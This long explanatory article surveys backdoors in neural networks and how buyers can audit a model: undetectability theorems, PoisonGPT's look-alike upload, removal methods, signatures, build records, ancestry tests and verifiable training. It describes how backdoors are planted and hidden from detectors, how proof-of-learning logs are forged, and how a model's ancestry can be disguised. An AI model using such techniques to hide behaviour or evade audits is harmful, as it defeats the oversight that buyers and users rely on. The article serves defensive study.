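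Cryptographers have good reasons to believe that such obfuscation is possible, but it is far too slow for practical use. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) points out a second obstacle, which is that the honest models in the comparison must contain obfuscated circuits too. A buyer who expects an ordinary network and receives an enormous scrambled circuit can refuse it without knowing whether it has a backdoor.

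Eggen and colleagues also describe a related result for language models by Draguns and co-authors. No efficient search can find an input that triggers that backdoor, even with full access to the weights, but an auditor might still notice that something is there. A scanner like Microsoft's, which flags a model only after finding an input that changes its behaviour, would fail on such a model.

### Deep networks with a random first layer

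Bogdanov and colleagues moved the theory to networks of many layers in July 2026. Their theorem requires three things of the network:

- The first layer is a table of random numbers from a normal distribution. It turns $n$ input numbers into a much smaller number $m$, and training never changes it.
- The later layers neither stretch nor squash differences too much. If two inputs to these layers differ, the outputs differ by a similar amount, within fixed factors.
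- The inputs are whole numbers in a limited range, such as pixel values from 0 to 255.

The attacker secretly picks a pattern and rigs the first layer so that adding the pattern to any input leaves the output nearly unchanged. Training then continues as normal. The theorem bounds the total variation distance between the honest and backdoored files, including all their weights, by about $\sqrt{m/n}$, ignoring constants and a logarithmic factor.

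The theorem also guarantees that the secret is valuable. Bogdanov and colleagues define a backdoor's strength as a ratio:

$$\text{strength} = \frac{\text{smallest output difference that an efficient outsider can achieve}}{\text{largest output difference when the owner adds the pattern}}$$

A strength above 1 means the owner can do something outsiders can't. Under a standard assumption about lattices, the guaranteed strength grows roughly as $2^{n/m}$, divided by factors that depend on the network's size and its later layers.

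Honest networks of this kind also contain patterns that the first layer almost ignores, but nobody knows what those patterns are. An honest file and a backdoored file could be identical, so the backdoor consists largely in what the trainer knows. This backdoor threatens the last of the buyer's five possible claims, that nobody has more control over the outputs than the user. To support that claim, the buyer needs evidence about who chose the random numbers, rather than an inspection of the file.

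### What a clean result is worth

A bound on the distance leads directly to a bound on what an audit can achieve. If the distance is at most $\varepsilon$, then a test with sensitivity $s$ and false positive rate $f$ must satisfy

$$s \le f + \varepsilon$$

By Bayes' rule, a clean result multiplies the odds of a backdoor by $(1-s)/(1-f)$. Substituting the highest possible sensitivity gives

$$\frac{1-s}{1-f} \;\ge\; 1 - \frac{\varepsilon}{1-f}$$

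Suppose that $\varepsilon$ and the false positive rate are both 5%. The sensitivity is then at most 10%, and a clean result multiplies the odds of a backdoor by at least 0.90/0.95, or about 0.947. A 1% prior would fall to no less than about 0.95%. With the error rates Microsoft measured on its own test models, a clean result lowered the same prior to 0.12%. A flag would be nearly as uninformative, raising the 1% prior to at most 2%.

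The auditor can lower the probability of a backdoor further only by rejecting more honest models. If the test flags half of all honest models, a clean result could lower the probability to 0.90%, and if it flags 90% of them, to 0.50%. Few suppliers would submit to an audit that nine out of ten honest models fail.

Running more scanners doesn't help either. Any combination of tests on one file is also a test on that file, so the same $\varepsilon$ applies to the combination. An auditor who received many models from the same supplier could do better, because the bound for $k$ independently trained models is $k\varepsilon$. If $\varepsilon$ is 5%, the bound reaches 100% at 20 models and no longer limits the auditor.

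Computational undetectability limits an efficient test's advantage to a negligible amount instead of 5%. For a large enough model, a clean result from any test that finishes in a reasonable time would leave the prior probability of a backdoor essentially unchanged.

### How large $\varepsilon$ is in practice

The size of $\varepsilon$ depends on how strongly the first layer compresses its input. If we ignore the constants, which the theorem does not state, an $\varepsilon$ of 5% requires an input about 400 times as long as the first layer's output. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 numbers, so the first layer would have to reduce these to about 376.

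Bogdanov and colleagues' demonstration compresses much less. They trained a small network to turn pictures of clothes into lists of numbers for comparison, and its first layer reduces 784 pixels to 256 numbers. Here $\sqrt{m/n}$ is about 0.57, too large for a useful guarantee. The guarantee on strength is no better, because the theorem divides $2^{n/m}$, about 8, by $\sqrt{nm}$, about 448. The team left calculating the actual distance to future work.

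The paper also gives a quick test that comes close to the theorem's limit. A backdoored first layer barely responds to changes along one direction, so the sum of its squared weights tends to be slightly smaller than in an honest layer. For an honest layer of 256 by 784 standard normal numbers, the expected sum is 200,704, with a standard deviation of about 634. The backdoor lowers the expected sum by about 256. A threshold halfway between the two expected sums would flag roughly 58% of backdoored layers and 42% of honest ones, which is only slightly better than guessing.

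In a separate experiment on single layers with 100 inputs, the team made the backdoor much stronger. Adding the owner's pattern changed the layer's output by less than a billionth, while the best of three search methods could not get the change below 0.03. The team acknowledges that backdoors this strong are no longer statistically hidden. They may still be computationally hidden, but nobody has proved it.

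### Whether the conditions hold for a model someone would buy

Most deep networks adjust all their weights during training, including those in the first layer, which could erase a pattern hidden in the initial random numbers. Aleksander Mądry, a machine learning researcher at MIT, told Quanta that proofs become far harder for networks with many layers because effects in one layer carry into the next.

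The 2026 theorem does not cover the hospital's X-ray classifier for another reason. The classifier has to reduce an image to two scores, urgent and routine, but the theorem only covers networks whose later layers output at least as many values as they receive. Bogdanov and colleagues built a comparison model instead of a classifier because of this restriction.

The 2022 white-box constructions and the 2026 one also require the attacker to rig the random numbers used in training. A buyer who commissioned the training could therefore block all three by supplying the numbers and checking that the contractor used them, which is part of verifying the training run. Someone who downloads a finished model cannot do this.

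The hardness assumptions are less of a weak point, although none of them is proved. If one-way functions did not exist, much of the cryptography that banks and governments rely on would be insecure. Cryptographers have also scrutinized lattice problems for years. The sparse PCA assumption gives a weaker guarantee, under which a detector's advantage over random guessing shrinks towards zero at an unspecified rate. The statistical theorem needs no hardness assumption to show that the backdoor is hidden. It uses the lattice assumption only to show that outsiders can't find a similar pattern themselves.

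All the computational guarantees concern what happens as models grow, and none specifies how large a model must be for the guarantee to hold. Collins, Cumberland and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features*, built the main 2022 white-box construction with ordinary scientific software. The secret key flipped 87% of the model's answers, compared with 49% for a random key, and a change of settings raised the secret key's rate above 99%. Six statistical tests found no difference between the backdoored model and a clean one. But the models had at most 128 inputs, and Collins and colleagues warn that nobody has shown the problem to be hard at that size. The six general-purpose tests are also a small sample of the efficient tests the theorem covers.

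### What the backdoor lets its owner do

The signature backdoor gives its owner more than the other constructions do, because the owner can get any answer on any input and nobody else can.

The 2022 paper argues that its lattice-based backdoor needs much smaller input changes than naturally occurring adversarial examples, the small changes that fool ordinary classifiers. However, it doesn't analyse whether an outsider could do as well without the key. Bogdanov and colleagues report that anyone can efficiently find stronger adversarial examples in these models than the backdoor provides, an observation they credit to Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn. By their measure, the backdoor's strength is below 1, so the secret key gives its owner no real advantage.

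The proof that the backdoor is undetectable remains valid, but the backdoor gives an attacker little advantage. Any competent attacker could fool this kind of model without the backdoor, so a buyer who cares about behaviour should reject it even if it was trained honestly.

With the 2026 backdoor, only the owner can add a pattern that the model almost ignores. This could help an altered picture pass as the original in a system that compares images, but it doesn't let the owner choose the output and would not turn an urgent X-ray into a routine one. Bogdanov and colleagues also suggest a benign use, in which a trainer proves authorship of a model by revealing a pattern that nobody else could have found.

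Using a backdoor can also expose it. Collins and colleagues point out that the guarantee covers the model but not a log of its inputs. The owner of the lattice-based backdoor adds the same secret offset each time they use it, so an investigator with the logs might notice that offset in unrelated inputs. One original input and its altered version are enough to reveal the key.

### How close the 2026 attacks come to ordinary networks

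Two papers from May 2026 try to close the gap with the image networks that people really use.

In *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026), Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues backdoored trained classifiers by changing their last layers, and masked the change with random noise. They tested three architectures, including a ResNet-18 and a Vision Transformer, on three image datasets. The average attack success rate was above 93% for every architecture on one dataset, but as low as 61% on another. Three published detectors had an average advantage of 0.12 against the backdoored models.

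Choudhary and colleagues also prove a theorem, based on sparse PCA, but it compares the backdoored model with the original plus noise, not with the original. Eggen and colleagues object that no natural training process produces this noisy model. Choudhary and colleagues anticipate the objection and argue that the noisy model gives the same answers as the original, so a sound detector must pass it. They conclude that a detector that can't tell it from the backdoored model must pass both.

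That argument works if the buyer insists on passing every harmless model. A buyer could reject any model with signs of added noise, since honest suppliers have little reason to add it. The theorem does not show that the noise is hard to notice. If the supplier claims the model is a copy of a public one, comparing the two files would expose the change.

Lost accuracy is a further problem for the attacker. On pictures of house numbers, the noisy ResNet-18 was right 94.3% of the time and the backdoored one 85.2%. A buyer who knew what accuracy to expect could catch many of these models with an ordinary accuracy test. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which concerns the limit as layers grow, but the layers in some of the tested networks are too small for the guarantee to mean much. The Vision Transformers lost less than 1.5 percentage points, so an accuracy test would reveal little about them.

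Eggen and colleagues instead plant a backdoor by strengthening a direction that the network has already learned for telling two classes apart. They tested the attack on ResNet-18 and Vision Transformer models, partly with medical images, and it succeeded on 85% to 100% of triggered images. Neural Cleanse, a well-known trigger-inversion detector, missed the backdoor in all 16 settings. They have no proof that the backdoor is undetectable, and they conjecture this only for buyers who can't train their own clean models for comparison.

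It's also unclear how much some of these backdoors add to the trigger's effect. In one test on blood cells, the trigger never worked on the clean Vision Transformer and worked 89% of the time on the backdoored one. In a test that turned cars into trucks, the trigger already worked 91% of the time on the clean model, and the backdoor raised this only to 95%.

As of late 2026, no one has proved that an attacker can put a useful backdoor in an ordinary trained network such that no efficient inspection can tell the backdoored network from its honest counterpart. This should give buyers little comfort, because existing detectors already miss attacks that have not been proved undetectable.

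### Removing a backdoor without finding it

Or Zamir, who co-wrote the 2022 paper, told Quanta that another approach is like hand sanitiser, because people can clean their hands without knowing whether they are dirty.

The 2022 paper gives one such method. The user adds random noise to several copies of the input, runs the model on each, and averages the answers. This disables a backdoor that depends on a change much smaller than the noise. The method needs only a few queries and requires no assumptions about how the attacker built the model. But more noise makes the answers worse, and an attacker who knows the noise level can use a larger change. The hospital worries about marks covering up to 2% of an X-ray, and noise strong enough to hide such a mark would probably hide the disease too.

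Fine-tuning is less dependable. The 2022 paper proves that an attacker can convert any network into one of similar size that gives the same answers but does not change under gradient descent, the standard training method. A buyer might notice that fine-tuning had no effect, but would still have the backdoor.

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer, Vafa and Vaikuntanathan, 2024) develops the idea of removal further, with methods that exploit structure in the correct answers, which the attacker doesn't control. In the simplest example, the correct answers follow a linear rule $f$, so $f(x) = f(x+r) - f(r)$ for any $r$. To get the answer for $x$, the user picks $r$ at random, queries the model at $x+r$ and at $r$, and subtracts the second answer from the first. If $r$ is uniformly random over a suitable finite set, each query on its own is also uniformly random, so the shift by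 $r$ hides any trigger in $x$. If the model is wrong on 1% of random inputs, the result is wrong at most 2% of the time, whatever the attacker put in $x$.

The 2024 paper proves results for correct answers that are close to linear or polynomial functions, and for functions in which a few simple periodic patterns account for much of the whole. All its methods need only queries, so they would also work on a hosted model. But it is hard to know whether a real task has the required structure. Nobody has shown that the correct labels for chest X-rays have it, and the structure of a good discharge letter is even harder to express as a formula.

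### When a defender can win

In *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024), Christiano, Hilton and co-authors ask more generally which kinds of model can be defended against backdoors at all. They define a game in which the attacker starts with a function from a known class and receives a randomly chosen trigger. The attacker must change the function's output on that trigger and leave it the same on almost all other inputs, and the changed function must still belong to the class. The defender then receives a function and an input, and has to decide whether the input is the trigger.

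If functions in the class are easy to learn from examples, the defender can run the suspect function on many random inputs, train a fresh model on the results, and compare the two on the input in question. The random examples almost certainly miss the trigger, so if the input contains it, the fresh model is likely to give the ordinary answer while the suspect gives the attacker's. Christiano and co-authors prove that any class that is efficiently learnable in this sense is also efficiently defendable. The reverse is false, and for decision trees of moderate size, defending is easier than learning.

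With unlimited computing power, whether a class of functions can be defended depends essentially on its VC dimension, a measure of how many inputs its functions can label in every possible way. With realistic computing power, some classes cannot be defended. If indistinguishability obfuscation is possible, the class of all circuits of moderate size is one of them.

These results don't contradict the 2022 theorems, because the game gives the attacker a random trigger. A real attacker chooses the trigger, and could pick an input so unusual that a freshly trained model would be unreliable on it too. The defender in the game also detects the trigger when it arrives as an input, which helps someone monitoring a model in use but doesn't certify the model before purchase.

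Large neural networks fall between decision trees and arbitrary circuits, and nobody has proved whether a defender can detect backdoors in the ones people buy. Activation matching, the method of Haselhorst and colleagues, resembles the defender's strategy because both compare the suspect model with a second model trained to imitate it. Activation matching has no comparable proof, because its triggers were not random and nobody has shown that the second model must learn everything except the backdoor.

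## Checking that the file and its history are what the supplier says

Evidence about a model's origin can help when inspecting the weights fails, because it does not depend on a backdoor leaving a trace in them. A model's provenance is the record of where the model, its data and its code came from, and who handled them. The easiest provenance checks show only that a file came from a particular publisher and has not changed since.

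### PoisonGPT

*PoisonGPT* (2023), by Huynh and Hardouin of the security company Mithril Security, shows why even those basic checks matter. They altered GPT-J-6B, an open language model from the research group EleutherAI, so that it named Yuri Gagarin as the first man on the moon. They used ROME, a method that rewrites one fact in a model's weights without retraining it. The edited model's accuracy differed from the original's by only 0.1% on ToxiGen, a benchmark for toxic language that was unlikely to reveal a false fact about the moon.

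They uploaded the model to Hugging Face under the name "EleuterAI", leaving out the "h". Only EleutherAI's administrators can upload to the real account, so the attack relied on users misreading the name. The attack was a demonstration, and according to a press report in the AI Incident Database, the page warned visitors that it was not the real EleutherAI. Hugging Face disabled the repository after the pair publicly admitted that the model was malicious.

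### Hashes

A cryptographic hash is a short code computed from a file's contents. Changing any part of the file changes the hash. Nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with the same hash, so if two files' hashes match, the files are the same.

Whoever supplies the hash is vouching for the file. The poisoned model would have matched a hash copied from the lookalike EleuterAI page, but not one from EleutherAI. An attacker who takes over a download page can replace both the file and the hash, so a buyer should get the hash by another route, such as the contract.

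A buyer can also record the hashes of the version it tested and have its servers refuse anything else. Kliukovkin (2026), in *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving*, explains that this protects against corrupted files, compromised storage and links redirected to a different version. Hashing a model while it downloaded added less than 0.1% to the delivery time, but hashing it in a separate pass afterwards added up to 53%.

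### Signatures

A digital signature ties a file to an identity. The publisher signs with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a standard format from the Open Source Security Foundation. The publisher hashes every file in the model, including the configuration and tokenizer, and signs the list of hashes. The buyer's software checks the signature, recomputes the hashes and compares them with the list. Because the list can cover more than the weights, this would also reveal a change to a chat template. The attacker behind three of the malicious repositories Düzgün describes hid instructions there.

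Anyone who steals a signing key can sign any file as its owner. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* describes a way to sign models without keeping a key. The publisher's system proves its identity through an existing login and receives a certificate that lasts just long enough to sign one model. Sigstore then records the signature and certificate in a public log. A publisher that monitors the log can see if a rogue employee has signed a model in its name.

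Anyone can sign a model, so the buyer has to specify whose signature to expect. The misspelled EleuterAI account could have produced a valid signature, and the check would have failed only for a user who specified EleutherAI as the signer.

*Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a paper from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), points out that a signature prevents a model hub from altering a file unnoticed. It also recommends signing as soon as training ends, since an insider could tamper with the model between training and publication.

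Many people, however, run a quantized copy instead of the signed file. The copy stores each weight less precisely to save memory, and often a different party made it. Liu and Tsai (2026) observe in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* that a dishonest converter can put a valid signature on a backdoored copy. An outsider could expose the fraud by repeating the conversion and comparing the files, but only with a full record of how the converter did it. Liu and Tsai checked 198 of the most downloaded repositories in GGUF, a common format for quantized copies, and none had that record.

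Often only a few details are missing. In a trial on four of the repositories, the pair reproduced seven of eight files exactly on one type of processor, once they had worked out a compiler setting and the precision used for each part of the model. A buyer can avoid the problem by checking the original weights and converting them itself. Neither reproducing the supplier's file nor converting the weights independently helps if the original weights are malicious.

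### Build records

A signed build record describes how a file was made, and its value depends on who wrote it. The usual framework is SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts). SLSA's *Build* track has three levels above zero:

- At level 1, a record exists, but it may be unsigned and is trivial to forge. It mainly catches honest mistakes.
- At level 2, a hosted build platform generates and signs the record, which reveals tampering after the build.
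- At level 3, the platform also isolates builds from one another and keeps its signing key away from the steps that the supplier controls. Forging the record then requires an exploit that most attackers could not manage, even with an insider's access or a stolen password.

For a model, the "build" would be the training run. A level 3 record could identify the platform, code and dataset that produced the file, so the buyer would not have to take the supplier's word for them. The levels only require the record to name the main inputs, so it might omit a base model that the training script downloads partway through. SLSA was designed for software, and Sigstore describes trusted provenance for machine learning as a future step. Stronger proofs about the training run need the methods in the next section.

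### Bills of materials

An AI bill of materials lists what went into a model, such as its base model, datasets and software. *Providing Assurance and Scrutability on Shared Data and Machine Learning Models* (2021) proposes also including the human work. The supplier vouches for the list. A signature on it shows who made the claims but not whether they are true.

The list still helps if a dataset turns out to contain poisoned examples, because a buyer can look up which of its models used that dataset. Buyers can also test some entries. *Auditing Data Provenance in LLM Fine-tuning via Intrinsic Distributional Fingerprints* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares a model's outputs with a known dataset to judge whether the model was fine-tuned on it. The test worked even when the trainer had paraphrased the data to hide its use. But it can only show that a model used a particular dataset, and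 a buyer worried about poisoning needs to know that the model used nothing else.

| Evidence | Who vouches | Attack it can stop | Attack it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hash | Whoever supplied the hash | A swapped or altered file | A false hash published with a false file |
| Signature | The holder of the signing identity | An impersonated publisher, or a file altered after signing | Anything done before signing |
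| Build record, SLSA level 2 or 3 | The build platform | Tampering after the build and, at level 3, during it | Poisoned data in the official training set |
| Bill of materials | The supplier | An undeclared base model, if someone checks the list | Anything left off the list that nobody can test for |

### A valid signature on a poisoned model

Suppose a supplier trains a model on scraped web pages, some of which an attacker has poisoned, and the poisoned pages give the model a backdoor. If the supplier lists the dataset, keeps a level 3 build record and signs the model, it will still pass every check on its file and history.

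CoSAI acknowledges that signing a model does not guarantee its robustness. Its approach relies on reputation. Buyers decide whom to trust, believe what those suppliers sign, and trust them less if a claim proves false. This could work well for inflated benchmark scores, which other people can check. But a backdoor might never be discovered, and a supplier who didn't know about the poisoned pages has made no false claim.

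A valid signature should still lower the buyer's estimate of how likely a backdoor is. It rules out tampering by the hub, mirror sites and anyone who could interfere with the download, so any backdoor would have to come from the supplier, its staff or its sources of data and code.

### Checking a declared base model

A fine-tuned model starts from the weights of its base model, so it can inherit a backdoor, as the Swedish sign classifier did in Gu and colleagues' experiment. *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (Nguyen, Le and Babar, 2026) traced 419 fine-tuned descendants of models that a public security database had flagged. Many flags concern unsafe file formats rather than learned backdoors, and a descendant does not always inherit the problem. But a buyer who doesn't know the base model can't check whether it has been flagged.

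On Hugging Face, naming a model's base model is optional, and nobody verifies the name given. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) cites a finding that more than 60% of models there name no parent. It also describes a dispute from July 2025, when an anonymous group reported that a statistical profile of the weights in Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE correlated at 0.927 with that of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. Unrelated models usually score about 0.3 to 0.7. Huawei denied that its model was derived from Alibaba's.

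Tests of ancestry work because fine-tuning usually changes weights only slightly. One of the four signals in modelDNA takes samples $a$ and $b$ from the same positions in two models and computes their cosine:

$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{\sum_i a_i b_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i a_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i b_i^2}}$$

One tool checks whether a model was derived from another, using only 100 to 300 megabytes of a 15-gigabyte model. It gave a quantized copy of the open model Mistral-7B a similarity score of 0.998 against the original and 0.003 against an unrelated model of the same shape. In its main test, it picked the right parent for all 13 derived models and raised no false alarms on 107 unrelated pairs. With so few models and pairs tested, it could still miss about one derived model in five, or wrongly match nearly 3% of unrelated pairs.

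*Spanner* (Ritch, 2026) measures the distance between two models as an angle, from 0 for identical weights to about 1.571 for unrelated ones. Fine-tuned models had a median distance of 0.141 from their bases. Ritch then checked 101 parent labels on Hugging Face. Two models appeared unrelated to their listed parents, and a handful of others were much closer to a different model. For example, eight models from one project listed Qwen3-1.7B as their parent at a distance of 0.287, but were only 0.003 to 0.004 from Qwen3-1.7B-Base, an earlier stage of the same model.

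Ritch does not conclude that the labels are wrong. Judging by its name, one of the two apparently unrelated models is half the size of its listed parent, and Spanner can miss a relationship after heavy pruning (removing parts of a network). For example, it missed the documented relationship between Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.2-1B, which was made by pruning the 8B model and then training the result on a larger model's outputs.

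Distillation, which trains one model on another's outputs, passes on behaviour without copying weights, so tests based on weights can't detect it. *Spanner* recommends adding a test that compares outputs, like the one in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025), which also works on hosted models. Similar outputs don't prove that two models share weights, though, because models can behave alike without sharing any.

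A supplier could also try to hide a model's ancestry. Bin Adil and Aamir acknowledge that deliberately rearranging the weights defeats three of their four signals, and Ritch did not test Spanner against an adversary. A match is therefore more informative than a failure to match. It is hard to see how a model could closely match a base without using its weights, but a model that matches no base may still be derived from one if the supplier disguised the connection.

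Even a close match does not rule out a second parent. People often merge models by averaging their weights, and in Ritch's tests merged models were about as close to each parent as fine-tuned models were to their bases. If $y$ is a sample from the merged model and $x_1, x_2, \ldots$ are samples from its possible parents, then Bin Adil and Aamir estimate each parent's share $\alpha_i$ by fitting

$$y \approx \sum_i \alpha_i x_i, \qquad \sum_i \alpha_i = 1$$

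For a merged model whose parents had published shares of 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30, the method recovered shares of 0.371, 0.347 and 0.291. It covers only the parent models that the buyer thinks to include.

### How widely people use these checks

CoSAI reports that every model NVIDIA has published in its NGC Catalog since March 2025 has been signed in the OpenSSF format. HiddenLayer, a security company that helped develop the format, says that Google's Kaggle is adopting it too. Nobody seems to have published how many models on Hugging Face are signed, or how many have bills of materials.

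Few buyers appear to check a model's file or history. According to Kliukovkin, verifying signatures when a server loads a model was still a manual job in July 2026. Nguyen and colleagues analysed 1,156 Python files from 817 projects and found no recurring code that verified a model's provenance. All of those projects used flagged models, so their developers may be less careful than most. Some may also check files outside the code.

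Ordinary software often goes unsigned too. *Claimed or Attested?* (2026) found signatures on 17.59% of 5.9 billion recorded code changes. A determined community can get much further with reproducible builds. Liu and Tsai report that more than 96% of packages in one release of the Debian operating system produced identical files when rebuilt.

### A company downloads a fine-tuned model

Suppose an insurance company wants a version of Qwen3-1.7B that a small firm has fine-tuned to summarise claims and published on Hugging Face. The company could make these checks in order:

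1. Reach the firm's account through a link on its own website, to avoid a look-alike name.
2. Download one fixed version, hash every file, and compare the hashes with a list that the firm sends separately.
3. Verify the signature against the firm's identity. If there is no signature, the company can sign its own copy, which protects the file only from then on.
4. Make any quantized copy from the verified files.
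5. Read the bill of materials, and ask for the build record and who signed it.
6. Get the base model from Qwen's official account, verify it in the same way, and compare the two sets of weights. If they match, the company can also use detectors that need the exact base model, such as Khilar's.
7. Have the server check the hashes whenever it loads the model, because someone could alter the files after the first check.

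If these checks pass, the company knows that it has the file the firm released and has good evidence that the model descends from Qwen3-1.7B. It still doesn't know whether someone at the firm planted a backdoor, whether the fine-tuning data was poisoned, or whether the base model already had a backdoor when Qwen released it. Comparing the weights doesn't resolve any of these questions, since a backdoored fine-tune can match its base as closely as a clean one.

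## Verifying how the model was trained

To answer the questions that its checks left open, the insurance company needs evidence about the training itself. The claim to check is that these weights are what a particular program produces from particular data, starting weights $W_0$ and a random seed $s$:

$$W = \text{Train}(\text{code}, \text{data}, W_0, s)$$

The seed is a number that a program uses to generate all the random choices in a training run, such as the order of the examples. When a developer trains a model from scratch, the seed normally also determines the initial weights, $W_0$. Verifiable training is any procedure that lets an outsider check a developer's claim about how a model was trained.

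The obvious way to verify how a model was trained is to repeat the training and compare the resulting weights. For a small image classifier this might take a few hours, and a buyer who has the code and data should probably do it. For large models it is too expensive to do often. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, point out that a government checking every model this way would have to spend as much on computing as all AI developers combined. The comparison would also usually fail, because even an honest repeat rarely produces exactly the same weights.

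### Why honest runs differ

Computers store most numbers to limited precision and round after each operation, so the order of a sum can change its result. With three significant digits, (1000 − 1000) + 0.4 gives 0.4, but 1000 + (−1000 + 0.4) gives 0 because −1000 + 0.4 rounds to −1000. A GPU, the kind of processor that trains most models, splits a long sum into many parts and computes them in parallel, and different types of GPU split it differently. Each training step starts from the results of the last one, so tiny differences can grow.

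*OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) describes several other causes. Some programs round once when computing $a \times b + c$, and others round twice. Apple's GPUs treat numbers extremely close to zero as zero, while NVIDIA's keep them by default. The same seed produces different random numbers on an ordinary processor, an NVIDIA GPU and an Apple GPU. Conventional software also changes the order of the training examples when the number of GPUs changes.

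Later work suggests that this noise comes mostly from software and chip design, although Choi and colleagues thought some of it was irreducible. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) found that separate cards of the same GPU model gave identical outputs when running an LLM. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) found that three different GPU models computed slightly different values even with a leading fix installed. Both papers studied inference, not training, but they suggest that an auditor can avoid much of this noise by renting the same kind of GPU as the trainer used.

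### Re-running sampled segments

Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, proposed a check that costs less than a full repeat:

1. During training, the trainer saves checkpoints, which are copies of the weights, and records the settings and which examples it used between one checkpoint and the next.
2. The verifier receives this log and picks some of the segments between checkpoints.
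3. For each one, the verifier loads the earlier checkpoint, trains on the recorded examples in the recorded order, and gets weights $\hat{W}_i$.
4. The verifier accepts the segment if these are close enough to the trainer's own next checkpoint: $d(\hat{W}_i, W_i) \le \epsilon$.

*Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023) includes a tolerance $\epsilon$ in its formal definition of a valid log. The tolerance allows for rounding differences, but it also lets a dishonest trainer make small changes.

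Jia and colleagues wanted to stop a thief from claiming to have trained a stolen model, so they aimed to make forging a training log at least as much work as training the model. That may not deter a supplier who plants a backdoor, because the supplier has already trained the model and may be willing to do more work to produce a convincing false log.

The log also turned out to be easier to forge than they had hoped. *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022) is one of several papers that attacked the scheme, and Choi and colleagues summarise the known forgeries:

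- The forger chooses "random" starting weights that are already close to the final ones. Statistical tests of randomness are too loose to prevent this.
- The forger alters or reorders the training examples so that each update moves the weights in a chosen direction.
- The forger joins two runs, reporting early checkpoints from an innocent run and later ones from a run on undisclosed data. The join shows up as an unusually large change in the weights.
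- To hide that jump, the forger inserts averages of the two runs' weights as false checkpoints.

### Testing the declared data against the checkpoints

Choi and colleagues designed cheaper tests that work on every segment. They rely on the fact that a language model does slightly better on examples it has just seen. For an example $d$ and weights $W$, the memorisation score is

$$M(d, W) = \text{average loss on held-out examples} - \text{loss on } d$$

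The average score for a segment's examples peaks at the checkpoint immediately after that segment. False checkpoints made by averaging don't have this peak, and if the trainer skipped some of the declared data, too many examples lack the usual jump in score. With a 1% sample of the data, the tests add about 1.3% to the computation needed for training, not counting any segments the verifier re-runs. The main experiments used GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters, and saved a checkpoint after every 1,000 of 18,000 steps.

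To stop the trainer from choosing convenient starting weights or steering the updates, Choi and colleagues derive the seed from the data:

$$s = H(h_1, h_2, \ldots, h_n, r)$$

Here $h_i$ is the cryptographic hash of example $i$, $r$ is a 32-bit number that the trainer picks, and $H$ hashes the whole list into one number. The seed sets both the starting weights and the order of the data. Changing one character in one example changes both, so a forger can't tailor an example to the point in training when the model will see it.

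These tests are much better at finding missing data than extra data, which limits their use here because an attacker can plant a backdoor by adding data. The verifier can't compute a memorisation score for an undisclosed example. Re-running a segment did reveal extra examples when they made up 5% of that segment and came from a different source. But Choi and colleagues acknowledge that a modest addition to a few segments would go undetected, and that their method can't yet detect inserted backdoors or small edits to the weights. The method also doesn't cover reinforcement learning, which developers now use in training language models, because the training data doesn't exist in advance.

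### Making every step repeatable

If two honest training runs match exactly, the auditor doesn't need to allow for numerical differences. Megha Srivastava, Simran Arora and Dan Boneh achieved exact matches in 2024 for a small image model and GPT-2, across three types of NVIDIA GPU. The trainer computes at higher precision than necessary, rounds the intermediate results, and records which way it rounded the borderline cases. An auditor with a different GPU uses that record to round them the same way.

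Donaghy and colleagues at the company Gensyn instead fixed the order of every sum and made all types of processor follow the same rounding rules. Their random number generator computes each number from the seed and a position, so the numbers don't depend on how many GPUs share the work. They used this system to train Open-1B, a language model with 1.6 billion parameters, on 400 billion tokens. They published the data, the training code, a hash for each step and a checkpoint every 100 steps. Anyone can replay part of the run on an ordinary computer, and a difference of one bit would show that the published record is wrong.

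The method ran at about a fifth of the speed of standard software on the 48 GPUs that trained Open-1B. Partly for this reason, the team trained Open-1B on only a tenth as much data as OLMo 2 1B, a comparable open model, and it averages 25.4 on a set of benchmarks where OLMo 2 1B averages 31.9.

A single GPU of the same type would take more than three and a half years to replay the whole run, so Donaghy and colleagues want many volunteers to check a few steps each. Checking only part of the run might miss a backdoor. Replaying 8 of the 810 intervals between checkpoints would take about 13 GPU-days. If the trainer had added undeclared examples to 250 of the intervals, auditors would have about a 95% chance of catching it. The chance drops to 22% with 25 affected intervals and 1% with one. In an experiment by Souly and colleagues, 250 documents were enough to plant a simple backdoor. That many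 could fit into one step of Open-1B's main training phase, though nobody has shown that such a short burst would leave a lasting backdoor.

Repeatable training is also spreading beyond this project. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reports that the company Thinking Machines Lab helped make reinforcement learning fully reproducible, and *Different Parallelism, Same Bits* (2026) cites an NVIDIA guide to repeatable training of large models.

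### Zero-knowledge proofs of training

A supplier may not want anyone to see its data or weights. A zero-knowledge proof lets the supplier convince a buyer that a computation was correct without revealing its secret inputs:

1. The supplier publishes commitments to the data and starting weights. A commitment is a short code that fixes a value without revealing it.
2. The supplier expresses each training step as equations between whole numbers, with lookup tables for functions such as exponentials.
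3. A program generates a proof that the committed values satisfy the equations.
4. The buyer checks the proof, usually in seconds. If the cryptographic assumptions hold, a false proof has a negligible chance of passing.

Generating the proofs takes far longer than the training. In a comparison from *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a system called Kaizen needs 882 seconds to prove one training step of an image network with 10.1 million parameters. At that rate, proving 10,000 steps would take 102 days.

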